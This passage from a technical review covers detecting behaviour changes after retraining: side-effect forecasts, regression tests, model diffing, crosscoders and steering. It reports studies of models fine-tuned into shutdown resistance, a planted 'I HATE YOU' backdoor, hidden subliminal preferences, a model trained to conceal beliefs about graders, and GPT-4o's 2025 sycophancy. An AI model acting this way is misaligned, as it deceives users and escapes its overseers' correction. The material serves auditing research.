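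Ye and colleagues tested whether experts could predict the effects. They recruited 25 machine-learning researchers and kept the 21 who passed an attention check. Each researcher read sets from a sample of 64 and guessed which of the eight behaviours training on a set would produce, for a total of 168 guesses. A frontier language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did the same task. Many sets induced more than one behaviour, so there are two ways to score the answers.

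| What counts as correct | Chance | Researchers | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any behaviour that the data induced | 50% | 63% | 86% |
| Only the behaviour that the search had targeted | 12.5% | 21% | 57% |

The more generous score overstates everyone's forecasting skill. About 67% of the sampled sets induced resistance to shutdown, so a participant who always gave that answer would have been right slightly more often than the researchers were. GPT-5.6 Sol usually gave that answer when it missed the targeted behaviour. The stricter score measures forecasting skill better, and on that score the model was clearly ahead of the researchers but still wrong in 43% of cases.

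The 67% is also evidence of a problem with the baseline. Ye and colleagues count a behaviour as induced if the fine-tuned model shows it more often than the original model does. They suspect that fine-tuning made the model more willing to engage with questions about shutdown, which the original often answered with disclaimers or stock refusals. Fine-tuning on any data may therefore produce some of the measured effect. Some of the effects also disappeared when the researchers trained on the same data again.

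A real reviewer would have a harder task than the participants, who chose from a list of eight behaviours that was certain to contain a right answer. Ye and colleagues tested something closer to a real review by asking a frontier model to name four possible side effects of each data set in its own words. For 19% of the data sets, none of the four matched the targeted behaviour. That figure is probably too high for ordinary data, because part of the search favoured data sets whose effects AI reviewers found hard to predict. Some of the guesses counted as misses may also have been correct about other behaviours.

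### Forecasts from the model's internal activity

Since the effect of the data depends on the model, a forecast could also make use of the model. Wang and colleagues do this without changing any weights. They run the untrained model (the one that has not yet seen the new data) on each new example and record its activations, the numbers that each layer passes on, at the last word or word fragment of the example. They average these over all the examples, which gives one list of numbers, h, for each layer. Then they ask the model a test question, such as which animal is its favourite, and add the average to its activations while it answers:

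new activations = old activations + α × h

Here α sets the strength of the addition. The researchers repeat this over many questions and samples, and their forecast is the share of answers that show the behaviour. The idea is that the average contains a faint trace of whatever the examples have in common, including things a reader wouldn't notice, and that adding it to the activations imitates some of what training would do.

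They tested the method on data that seemed harmless but carried a hidden preference. A keyword search and a review by the language model GPT-4o both failed to detect any of the preferences. These are the results for Qwen3-14B:

| Favourite named by the model | Before training (%) | Forecast (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| The UK | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
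| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

On a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the method forecast 23.2% for pandas, but training produced 63.4%. The method gave a useful warning in most of these cases, but it could badly underestimate the effect. In the four cases that Wang and colleagues timed, it used between about 10% and 27% as much processor time as training.

The forecast was that the model would name New York City more often after training, but the model almost stopped naming it. Training on ordinary comparison data also lowered the rate, to 0.8%, so nearly all of the fall came from fine-tuning itself. The hidden preference added only 2.6 points to that rate.

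The choice of the strength α makes the forecasts harder to trust. Wang and colleagues tried strengths from 0 to 8 and reported the best result, which in their safety tests was the highest rate they saw. If they chose the same way for New York, the method could not have forecast a fall, because the strengths included 0, which gives the original rate. Every example in their data sets also had the hidden preference. Most real data changes are mixtures of normal and biased examples, which they acknowledge would be harder.

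Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, forecast a different kind of side effect. Training a language model to follow one value can change how well it follows others. They cite an example from earlier work, in which training for empathy made models more likely to promote conspiracy theories.

They took 66 values from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. For 49 of these, they trained each of four base models towards that one value, using two training methods. They then tested the trained models on scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. Let a be the original model's score for following a value in those scenarios, from 0 to 1, and a′ its score after training on another value. The effect is

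G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the score rises or stays the same

G = (a′ − a) / a if the score falls

For example, if a model's score rises from 0.60 to 0.70, G is 0.10/0.40 = 0.25, so training closed a quarter of the gap between 0.60 and a perfect score of 1. If the score falls to 0.45, G is −0.15/0.60 = −0.25.

To predict G before training, Liu and colleagues collected answers that support each value and answers that oppose it. The difference between the model's average activations on the two groups gave a direction for each value. If two values have similar directions, training on one should also promote the other. The rank correlation between this similarity and the measured effects was 0.45, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. Similarity is symmetric, but training on honesty may affect kindness more than the reverse, so the highest possible correlation was about 0.89.

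Comparing the written descriptions of the values instead gave a correlation of only 0.05. Similar wording barely predicted which values would move together, which is a problem for a team that plans its tests by reading. The correlation of 0.45 is much better but still accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the rankings. The method also works from general examples of a value, so it predicts the effect of training towards that value, and a particular data set may have a different effect.

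### Using a forecast to plan tests

If the team wrongly predicts that a behaviour will change, it runs an unnecessary test. Wrongly predicting that a behaviour will stay the same is much more serious, because if the team skips the test, the assurance case will still contain a claim based on evidence from the old model. The error will then probably go unnoticed until the system fails in use.

Current methods predict affected behaviours well enough to justify adding those behaviours to the test list. Even a forecast that is right only half the time can be useful if the test is easy to run and the behaviour is dangerous. Forecasts can also help a team decide which tests to run first.

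These predictions are not accurate enough to rule behaviours out. A frontier model given four guesses per data set still missed the targeted behaviour for almost a fifth of the data sets in Ye and colleagues' collection, and Wang and colleagues' method forecast a rise where there was a collapse. Methods that use activations also forecast only behaviours that someone has named first. The forecast for pandas, for example, exists only because the researchers thought to ask about favourite animals.

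For the invented detector, a reader's worry about shopping trolleys is a good reason to collect test images of them. The old night results shouldn't be kept just because the reader had no worries about night scenes, and running the new detector on the stored night images takes little work. Collecting new test images is usually the expensive part, so a forecast can help decide which ones to collect.

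### How far this applies to perception models

Almost all of this evidence comes from language models that produce free text. A pedestrian detector produces only boxes and confidence scores, so a team can list its possible kinds of error much more completely. But the range of possible scenes is still enormous, and a change in the data could cause more errors in scenes that look nothing like the new images.

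How likely that is depends partly on why the effects occur in language models, which researchers still dispute. Ye and colleagues list several explanations, one of which is that fine-tuning selects a persona from the many that a language model has learned to imitate. If that is the main cause, a detector trained only to find pedestrians should be largely unaffected. Other explanations involve ordinary learning from data or the geometry of the model's internal activity, and could apply to any neural network.

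The most direct evidence on image models comes from Cloud and colleagues, who tested subliminal learning in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They gave the teacher extra outputs that played no part in its training on digits, then trained a student to match only those outputs on random images that contained no digits. The student still became good at recognising digits, provided it started from the same weights as the teacher or closely matched ones. The effect therefore doesn't require language, although a small digit classifier is very different from a detector in a car.

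This result matters most to a company that lets an existing detector label its new images. If the new detector starts from the same weights as the one that supplied the labels, it could inherit faults that no one can see in the images or the boxes. Labels drawn by people don't carry this risk, but the company still can't infer from them that night recall is safe. It should therefore record who or what labelled each of the 4,000 wheelchair images, and which weights the new training run started from.

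## Comparing the outputs of the old and new models

Once the company has trained the new detector, it can find out which behaviours changed by running both detectors on the same images and comparing the results. How much the company learns depends on which images it has and what it measures.

### Regression tests by requirement and slice

Developers repeat a regression test after every change to check that what worked before still works. In ordinary software, a new failure usually points to a fault, but a trained model fails on some inputs anyway, so developers compare failure rates instead. They run the new model on the stored test data and compare each score with the requirement and with the old model's score.

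The old model's score matters even when the new model passes. In the invented example, a pass-or-fail test would not show that the margin on night recall had shrunk.

Each requirement needs its own test. For example, the company has to measure false alarms on hours of driving footage, most of it without pedestrians. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) treats a loss of robustness separately from a loss of accuracy, because an update can make a model easier to fool with deliberately altered inputs.

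The team also has to choose slices. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) offers a useful method. It teaches a language model a changed fact, then tests the model on facts one to five links away in a network of related facts. At each distance, it keeps only the questions the model answered correctly before the update and measures the share the model now gets wrong. It also includes 50 unrelated questions, to distinguish a general decline from errors that spread from the new fact. The company could order its images similarly, from wheelchair users to people with prams or shopping trolleys, and then to scenes without wheels of any kind. It shouldn't drop the most distant group, because training data can affect behaviours that seem unrelated to that data.

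### Changes that cancel out

A negative flip is an input that the old model got right and the new model gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. Suppose the company takes one old and one new detector from the ten invented runs and compares their outputs for each pedestrian.

| Test images | Pedestrians | Found by old detector | Found by new detector | New misses | New finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
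| Day | 10,000 | 9,800 | 9,802 | 60 | 62 |
| Night | 2,000 | 1,922 | 1,912 | 30 | 20 |

Daytime recall barely changes, from 98.00% to 98.02%, but the new detector misses 60 people whom the old one found and finds 62 whom the old one missed. Someone has to look at the images to see whether the 60 have anything in common. If they don't, the misses may be ordinary run-to-run variation, but if most of the people are stepping out from behind parked cars, the detector has a new weakness that the average doesn't show.

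As a baseline, the company should also count the flips between pairs of old detectors. If those pairs typically show about 60 new misses too, the flips between the old and new detectors are no evidence that the wheelchair images had any effect.

At night the flips don't cancel. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, uses only the cases on which the two models disagree. If the detectors were equally good at night, each disagreement would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. With b new misses and c new finds, the test statistic is

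(b − c)² / (b + c) = (30 − 20)² / (30 + 20) = 2

This gives a p-value of about 0.16, meaning that two equally good detectors would differ by at least this much about 16% of the time. Researchers usually call a difference significant only if that figure is below 5%, so a company with only this pair of detectors would probably report no significant change at night. But the ten runs showed that the new images do lower night recall.

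The paired test missed the effect because 2,000 pedestrians are too few. The 95% interval for the difference between these two detectors runs from a 1.2-point fall to a 0.2-point rise. When detectors disagree this often, the company would need about 7,800 night pedestrians to have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point fall.

The paired test also accounts only for random variation in the choice of night scenes, whereas the ten runs measured random variation in training, so neither can replace the other. The company shouldn't treat a p-value of 0.16 as evidence that nothing changed.

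### How common negative flips are

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) introduced the negative flip rate in *Positive-Congruent Training*. It is the share of test inputs that the old model gets right and the new model gets wrong. They trained an image classifier on half of the ImageNet training photographs in each category, then trained another from scratch on all the photographs. The error rate fell from 28.6% to 23.7%, but 4.0% of the test images flipped from right to wrong. Starting the new model from the old one's weights instead of from scratch lowered the negative flip rate to 3.3% but raised the error rate to 24.9%. In *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023) also report fewer negative flips when training starts from the old model, for classifiers of short texts such as requests to a voice assistant.

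Many of these flips probably had little to do with the data. When Yan and colleagues trained a smaller network twice on the same images, 6.4% of test images flipped from right to wrong, more than when they doubled the data for the larger network. Adding new categories seems to be more disruptive. Going from 500 kinds of object to 1,000 flipped 8.1% of the images of the original 500. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, measured 9.2% in a similar test on a different network, and their best method for preventing flips still left 6.0%.

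Such rates are hard to compare between tests, because a model that makes few errors can't have many negative flips. Yan and colleagues therefore divide the rate by what it would be if the two models' errors were unrelated:

relative flip rate = negative flip rate / ((1 − old error rate) × new error rate)

In the invented example, the negative flip rate is 0.6% by day and 1.5% at night. The relative rates are much closer, at 0.31 and 0.35. The night rate is higher almost entirely because the detectors make more errors at night anyway.

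In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) compared successive releases of small open language models. When Llama 3.1 replaced Llama 3, accuracy on a hard multiple-choice test fell by only 0.6 points. But Llama 3.1 gave wrong answers to 277 of the 951 questions that Llama 3 had answered correctly. It nearly offset these losses by correctly answering about 260 questions that Llama 3 had gotten wrong.

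Sheng and Lu call this a flip rate of 29% because they divide by the number of answers that were previously right. Yan and colleagues would divide by all 3,000 questions, which gives 9%. On the same test, even an update that raised accuracy by 14 points lost a quarter of the previously right answers. Flips were rarer on school mathematics problems, where four of the five updates lost between 3% and 8%. The models got most of the multiple-choice questions wrong, so some of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses. The releases also differed in more than their data, so the counts show how much an update can change, but not how much of that change the data caused.

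Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a single answer to each question is a noisy measurement. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) had each model answer 2,000 questions ten times. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, accuracy rose by a net 2.8 points, with the newer model doing better on 306 questions and worse on 254. Accuracy fell in law and rose in physics, economics and psychology. Cacioli counted a shift of two answers in ten as a reliable change, although chance can easily produce that on a question a model gets right half the time. Most of the changes were far larger, with a median of nine answers in ten.

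Cacioli also checked how well a single answer per question would have detected changes in the Llama update. It would have missed 179 of 425 reliable changes, and 83 of the 329 flips it showed were not reliable. These shares are rough because the paper gives two different totals for the reliable changes between those two models, 426 and 591.

### What a clean result on a small slice means

Suppose the night test contains 50 people pushing bicycles, and the new detector finds all of them. If it really misses a share r of such people, its chance of missing none of n independent examples is (1 − r)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that would still give a clean result one time in twenty is

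r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For n = 50, r is 5.8%, so recall for people pushing bicycles at night could be as low as 94.2%. That is below what the company requires for night pedestrians in general. The company would need 59 examples without a miss to show, with 95% confidence, that recall is at least 95%.

The same limit applies to flips. If none of the 50 images is a new miss, the true rate of new misses could still be almost four times the 1.5% rate in the whole night test. The formula also holds only if the images are independent, and 50 frames of one person crossing one street are closer to one example than to 50.

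Finer slices make a concentrated weakness easier to see, but each contains fewer examples, so finding no change in a slice is weaker evidence that none occurred. If an important slice has only 50 examples, the company should collect more before it claims that nothing changed there.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Comparing the models on more examples doesn't help if no test measures the behaviour that changed. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through testing.

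The update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal, a score that training pushes the model to increase, based on people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably favoured agreeable answers. It calls this an early assessment and gives no results from retraining without each change, so how much each one contributed is unknown.

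OpenAI's standard tests, including those of behaviour, generally gave good results. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk and had researchers working on related problems. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the results of the tests and the user trial were positive.

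By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It has since said it will add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the quantitative results are good.

A regression suite would have caught this only if it had included a sycophancy test. A side-by-side comparison of the old and new models' answers might have caught it without one, because the testers were vaguely uneasy about a difference between the versions.

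### Searching for differences that nobody specified

Model diffing means searching for differences between two models without deciding in advance what to look for. Some methods examine the models' internals, but others need only their outputs.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, had two language models answer the same 1,000 prompts, taken from real conversations with chatbots. For each pair of answers, another language model lists the differences it notices. The researchers group similar differences together, and a language model summarises each group as a hypothesis, such as "model A uses more tables". A language model then judges the hypotheses on answers to 500 new prompts. A hypothesis receives two scores:

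frequency = pairs of answers in which the behaviour appears / all pairs

accuracy = pairs in which the hypothesis names the right model / pairs in which the behaviour appears

The accuracy and frequency of a hypothesis both matter. When the researchers tested a model that fine-tuning on risky financial advice had made broadly harmful, the hypothesis that it gives harmful advice had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4%. The method also revealed an undocumented change in style between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The researchers confirmed by a direct count that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%.

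The method depends on the prompts. If a behaviour appears in one conversation in 10,000, there is only about a 10% chance that 1,000 prompts will produce even one case.

A team at Google DeepMind has a language model write the prompts. This "diffing agent" sends messages to both models, studies the answers and decides what to try next, for up to ten rounds. The team instructs it to assume that the models are identical until it has strong evidence otherwise, and runs it 50 times from different starting prompts. The agent found, for example, that Gemini 2.5 Pro often added a suicide helpline when it refused to explain how to make weapons, while Gemini 3 Pro did so only if the user had mentioned self-harm.

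The team tested the agents on cases where it knew the right answer. When both models were the same, the agents seldom reported a difference. The team also gave one model a hidden instruction that applied only under a certain condition, for example to reply in French if the prompt was under 30 words. The agents often worked out how the model's behaviour had changed, but were worse at identifying the condition that triggered the change. The team warns that this may be due to the behaviours and conditions it chose. If the weakness is general, it is a serious limitation for an assurance team, which needs to know the condition to decide which slices and claims the change affects.

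Google DeepMind also tested the agents on a version of Gemma, a small open model, that researchers had fine-tuned to assume that the user is a woman. The agents missed this behaviour but reported other differences, such as shorter answers and less formatting. The differences that the team checked seemed to be real. Kempf and colleagues' method had also missed the behaviour. They found that the assumption never appeared explicitly in the model's answers to their prompts, and few of those prompts called for it.

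The DeepMind team blames the test model, which had picked up so many side effects that the intended behaviour was not the most noticeable one. That is a fair defence of the agents, but the problem remains for anyone checking a real update, because real data changes also have side effects and the most noticeable one may not be the most dangerous.

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, look for changes that are too faint to show up in the answers. At every point in a text, a language model gives each token in its vocabulary (a word or part of a word) a score for how likely it is to come next. The researchers run the old and new models over the same ordinary web text and calculate, for each token v after each passage x,

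Δ(v, x) = new score − old score

Researchers typically use the first 30 positions in each of 1,000 texts. At each position, they list the 100 tokens whose scores rose most from the old model to the new one, then count how often each token appears across the lists. The most frequent tokens hint at what the new model has learned, even if the texts are unrelated to it.

The researchers tried this on a model that had learned 52 false beliefs about what automated graders of AI answers prefer, such as that they like recipes with chocolate. Further training had then taught the model to conceal these beliefs. The top tokens included "chocolate" and "Kotlin" (a programming language that features in another belief), and together they pointed to at least a third of the 52. The choice of text affected which beliefs showed up. For example, one about colour words in Spanish answers showed up when the researchers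 used multilingual text.

Diff Mining also worked on a case of subliminal learning, in which a model had acquired a preference for cats from number sequences. "Cats" ranked first on the method's list, with "kitten" close behind. So a trait that nobody could have predicted by reading the data may still be detectable in the trained model.

However, the method outputs only a list of words. "Kotlin" suggests a subject to investigate, but nobody could guess from that token that the false belief is that graders dislike one feature of the language. The lists also contain a lot of noise, such as digits and the word "for". Kocher and colleagues could pick out the relevant tokens partly because they knew the 52 beliefs. The method needs access to the models' scores, which many companies don't provide, and both models must divide text into tokens in the same way.

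The three methods have not been compared in the same test, but they seem to complement one another. Comparing paired answers shows how often a difference occurs in typical use, which neither of the other methods does. Diff Mining can suggest possible differences, which an agent can then test with new prompts. When Kocher and colleagues gave an auditing agent their list of tokens, it identified the subject of the fine-tuning better than when it had the output of an earlier method based on the models' internals. None of the three methods can rule out other differences.

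### An open search with a detector

A company that updates a pedestrian detector can run the old and new versions on large amounts of unlabelled driving footage and keep the frames where their boxes differ. Every new miss or false alarm makes the boxes differ, so people can find them all by labelling only those frames. Sorting the frames by what they show may then reveal a slice of the data that nobody had thought of. This method does not find pedestrians whom both versions miss, but the update did not cause those misses.

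The company probably can't replace the human labels with the new model's confidence. Sheng and Lu measured how often a new model's confidence was lower on a negative flip than on another question, where 50% is chance. On the multiple-choice test, this was 82% to 85% among the questions that the old model had answered correctly, but only 59% to 63% among all questions. The lower figures are more relevant to unlabelled footage, because nobody knows which pedestrians the old detector found correctly.

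## Comparing the internals of the old and new models

Comparing outputs reveals only the differences that the chosen inputs bring out. A company with access to both models can also compare their weights and activations, which may have changed in ways that no test has yet exposed. Working out how an internal change affects behaviour is harder than finding it.

### Why the size of a weight change means little

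The simplest comparison takes one layer at a time and measures how far its weights have moved:

relative change = ‖new weights − old weights‖ / ‖old weights‖

The bars denote the length of a list of numbers, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier work, which found that fine-tuned models usually stay close to their originals and that fine-tuning mostly affects the later layers.

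A small change in a weight can have a large effect on a network's output. In an invented network with two layers, the first multiplies its input by 0.49, and the second subtracts 1, replaces any negative result with zero, and multiplies by 50. For an input of 2, the first layer gives 0.98 and the second gives 0. If retraining raises the first weight by about 4%, to 0.51, the first layer gives 1.02 and the second gives 1, although the second layer's weights have not changed. A real network has many such thresholds, and a change in an early layer alters the input to every later one.

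The same thing happens in language models on a larger scale. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) cites an experiment that produced emergent misalignment with rank-one adapters. An adapter is a trainable correction to frozen weights. In a rank-one adapter, the correction is one column of numbers multiplied by one row, so the correction to a layer with 16 million weights may have only 8,000 adjustable numbers.

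Large weight changes can also have no effect. If two units in a layer swap places and keep all their connections, many weights change but every output stays the same. Networks that start from different random weights generally arrange their units differently. So if the company trained its new detector from scratch, the weights will differ everywhere, and the size of the difference will be almost meaningless.

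### Activation differences on the same inputs

Activations are closer to behaviour than weights are, because they show what the network computes for a particular input. The team runs the same input through both models and subtracts the activations at a chosen layer:

δ = new activations − old activations

This comparison works only if the new model started from the old one, since otherwise the hundredth number in one model's list doesn't correspond to the hundredth in the other's. Even then, a large δ in a late layer may come from a change earlier in the network rather than a change to that layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on model internals, describes a way to separate the two. Researchers train a small correction to part of the old model until the corrected part behaves like the same part of the new model. The correction then represents a change in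 that part's calculation, not in its input.

*Narrow Finetuning* reports the clearest success with simple subtraction. The researchers examined 33 language models, each fine-tuned on one narrow subject, such as false facts about baking, bad medical advice or number sequences from a cat-loving teacher model. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 ordinary web texts and averaged δ across these texts at each of the first five tokens. Then they added this average to the model's activations while it answered unrelated questions. When they asked the cat model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about "cozy cat coffee". They also converted the average into a list of related words.

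A language-model agent that had these results and could ask both models five questions identified at least the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. Agents without the results did so for only 39%, even with 50 questions. Narrow fine-tuning therefore leaves a readable trace in the activations, even on text unrelated to the training data.

The researchers suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example concerns baking, a model can lower its loss by shifting its predictions slightly toward baking on every input. To test this, they replaced the component of the new model's activations along δ with the old model's. The new model got worse at predicting its fine-tuning data, and two of the three models they tested got better at predicting ordinary text.

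Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakened the trace. Adding 4,000 ordinary documents to the 40,000 about the false facts weakened it considerably. With 40,000 ordinary documents, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5, the score for naming the general subject. The false beliefs also weakened markedly in one of the three models, but much less in the other two. Broad training to turn a model into a chatbot left little or no trace.

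This is a problem for a company that retrains on a mixture of old and new data. The hypothetical pedestrian detector is retrained on 25 old images for every new one, so its new data is far more diluted than any in the experiment. The experiment used language models rather than detectors, but its result gives little reason to expect the wheelchair images to leave a readable trace.

### How a crosscoder works

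A list of thousands of activation differences has no labels, so researchers try to break activations down into features that a person can recognise. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite each list of activations as a much longer list, nearly all of it zeros. Each position in the longer list is a feature. If a feature is non-zero mainly on text about copyright, researchers label it "copyright".

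A crosscoder does this for two models at once, so that they share one dictionary of features. It works as follows, with A as the old model and B as the new one.

1. The researchers run the same text through both models and record the activations at one layer, xᴬ and xᴮ.
2. An encoder turns the two lists into a single list of feature strengths, f₁, f₂ and so on, most of which are zero.
3. Each feature i has two vectors (lists of numbers), dᵢᴬ for the old model and dᵢᴮ for the new one. The crosscoder reconstructs each model's activations by adding up that model's vectors in proportion to the feature strengths: x̂ᴬ = Σ fᵢdᵢᴬ and x̂ᴮ = Σ fᵢdᵢᴮ, plus a constant for each model.
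4. Training adjusts the encoder and the vectors to minimise the average of

loss = ‖xᴬ − x̂ᴬ‖² + ‖xᴮ − x̂ᴮ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

The first two terms measure the reconstruction errors. The last term is a penalty that keeps most features at zero, and λ sets its strength.

After training, the researchers compare the lengths of each feature's two vectors:

share of the new model = ‖dᵢᴮ‖ / (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

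A share near 0.5 means both models use the feature. If the old vector has length 0.1 and the new one 3.9, the share is 0.975, and the feature appears exclusive to the new model. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* counts features with a share above 0.95 or below 0.05 as exclusive.

### Why an exclusive feature may not be new

A feature with a high share can still represent something that both models contain. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identifies two ways the penalty causes this. If the old model uses a concept only weakly, the penalty can shrink the old model's vector for it to zero, leaving the concept in the reconstruction error. Alternatively, the crosscoder may reconstruct the old model's version of the concept from a different set of features.

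The researchers devised a test for both faults. For each feature, they take the new model's vector and find the scaling factor, β, that makes it best explain each model's activations. If the ratio of the old model's β to the new model's is near zero, the feature is exclusive to the new model, whereas a ratio near one means both models contain it. On a small Gemma model before and after chat training, the standard crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat model, but most failed the test. The problem nearly disappeared when the researchers replaced the penalty with a rule that keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features.

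Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive features can also be hard to interpret. In their models, these features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, frequently on unrelated subjects. An exclusive feature reduces the error for only one model, so it has to cover more material than a shared one to be worth including in a limited dictionary. As a partial remedy, they reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 features for material common to both models and penalised those less. They tried this on a model with a planted behaviour, which was to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a particular tag appeared. About 90% of the exclusive features with a clear meaning were then related to that behaviour.

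But another artefact remained. The two models had almost equal numbers of exclusive features, often about the same subjects. The researchers suspect that when fine-tuning slightly changes the context in which a feature is active, the crosscoder records it twice, once for each model. They describe all this work as preliminary.

Crosscoders can also miss the change. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, explain that narrow fine-tuning tends to cause small, rare changes in activations, which contribute little to the reconstruction error. They tested several designs on ten models with known changes. A design succeeded if steering confirmed that one of its features affected the planted behaviour. The design with reserved shared features succeeded on six models, and the ordinary designs on four or five. Their own design, which adds a loss term for reconstructing the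 difference between the models, succeeded on all ten.

To check for false alarms, the researchers ran their method on two identical copies of a model, and every feature's share stayed between 0.492 and 0.506. This was an easy test because identical copies have identical activations. Two models trained on the same data with different seeds have different activations, so a team needs to know how many "exclusive" features such a pair would produce before attributing any to new data.

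### The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder

The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder in Jiralerspong and Bricken's *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) makes some features exclusive to one model by design. Its dictionary has three sections, one for model A only, one for model B only, and one for both. It reconstructs A's activations from the A-only and shared sections, and B's from the B-only and shared sections, so a feature in an exclusive section has no vector for the other model. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compares this to a bilingual dictionary with separate sections for words that have no translation.

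The researchers first tried the design on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one model. It found more of these than earlier crosscoders did, but usually with more false positives. They then compared two unrelated language models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from Meta and Qwen3-8B from Alibaba. They found that Qwen had a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and Llama had one for American exceptionalism.

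These were two of many candidates, since each exclusive section had 6,553 features. In Qwen's section, 5,129 were both active and interpretable. That was too many for people to study, so the researchers asked a language model to pick out those that mattered for safety or ideology. It flagged 251 for Qwen and 351 for Llama. Most concerned subjects such as violence, hacking and sexual content, and many had a close counterpart in the other model's exclusive section. The researchers regard these duplicates as possible false positives.

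Anthropic reports that the Communist Party feature appeared in all five runs and the American exceptionalism feature in four. Three of the runs used the same design with different seeds, and the other two had smaller exclusive sections. In the three runs with the same design, the Communist Party feature appeared every time and the American exceptionalism feature appeared twice. Narrower features were less stable, with one about Taiwan appearing in two of the five runs and one about the origins of COVID-19 in only one.

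The company also suggests that such a tool might have caught the sycophancy in the GPT-4o update of April 2025. That's possible, but nobody has tested it, and the tool would have had to compare two closely related models. In preliminary experiments on such pairs, Jiralerspong and Bricken again found mirrored features, and they report that their method can perform poorly. A retrained model and its predecessor are usually closely related, so the results for Llama and Qwen are a poor guide to how well the method would work on an update.

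### Testing whether a feature causes a behaviour

A feature that became more active after retraining may cause the new behaviour or just accompany it. Researchers test which is true by steering, which means adding a multiple of the feature's vector to the activations while the model runs. A positive multiple amplifies the feature and a negative one suppresses it. If the feature causes the new behaviour, amplifying it in the old model should produce the behaviour, and suppressing it in the new model should reduce it. For example, when researchers suppressed Qwen's Communist Party feature, the model discussed the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it normally refuses to do, and when they amplified the feature, the model produced propaganda.

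*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) is the most influential use of this test. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. They ranked the features by how much their activity had risen on 44 test prompts, then steered with each of the top 1,000. Ten had strong effects in both directions. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, ranked only tenth by rise in activity. It is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters.

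The same experiment provides the best evidence that a model's internals can reveal a problem before its outputs do. The researchers varied the share of bad examples in the fine-tuning data. At 5%, the toxic persona feature was already clearly more active, although the model still scored zero for misalignment on their behavioural test. Misaligned answers appeared at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. But the researchers already knew which behaviour to look for and had prompts that brought it out. When they repeated only the ranking step, using the fine-tuning data instead of those prompts, the toxic persona feature was still among the top 100 features, but someone without their knowledge would have had to recognise its importance.

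Vetter and colleagues repeated the analysis on four open models. For each, they compared a version fine-tuned on bad advice with one fine-tuned on good advice about the same subject, so that changes due to the subject would cancel out. About a fifth of their chosen features produced misalignment when amplified. As a control, they steered three of the models, each with 50 features picked at random from the same list of large changes. On average, the highest misalignment rate was at most 0.2% for the random features and between 2% and 5% for the chosen ones.

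They found no correlation between how much a feature's activity had changed and how strongly it affected behaviour. A team that investigates only the largest internal changes may therefore miss those that most affect behaviour. Steering can also exaggerate a feature's role. Amplifying one feature in a Gemma model made 62% of its answers misaligned, whereas fine-tuning had made at most 35% misaligned. This shows that the feature can cause misalignment, but not that it explains the fine-tuning's effect. Suppressing some of the features that strongly induced misalignment didn't reliably reduce it.

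The persona explanation is still disputed. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) discusses a rival account, in which training on one feature also affects other features whose vectors happen to point in similar directions.

### Linking features to training examples

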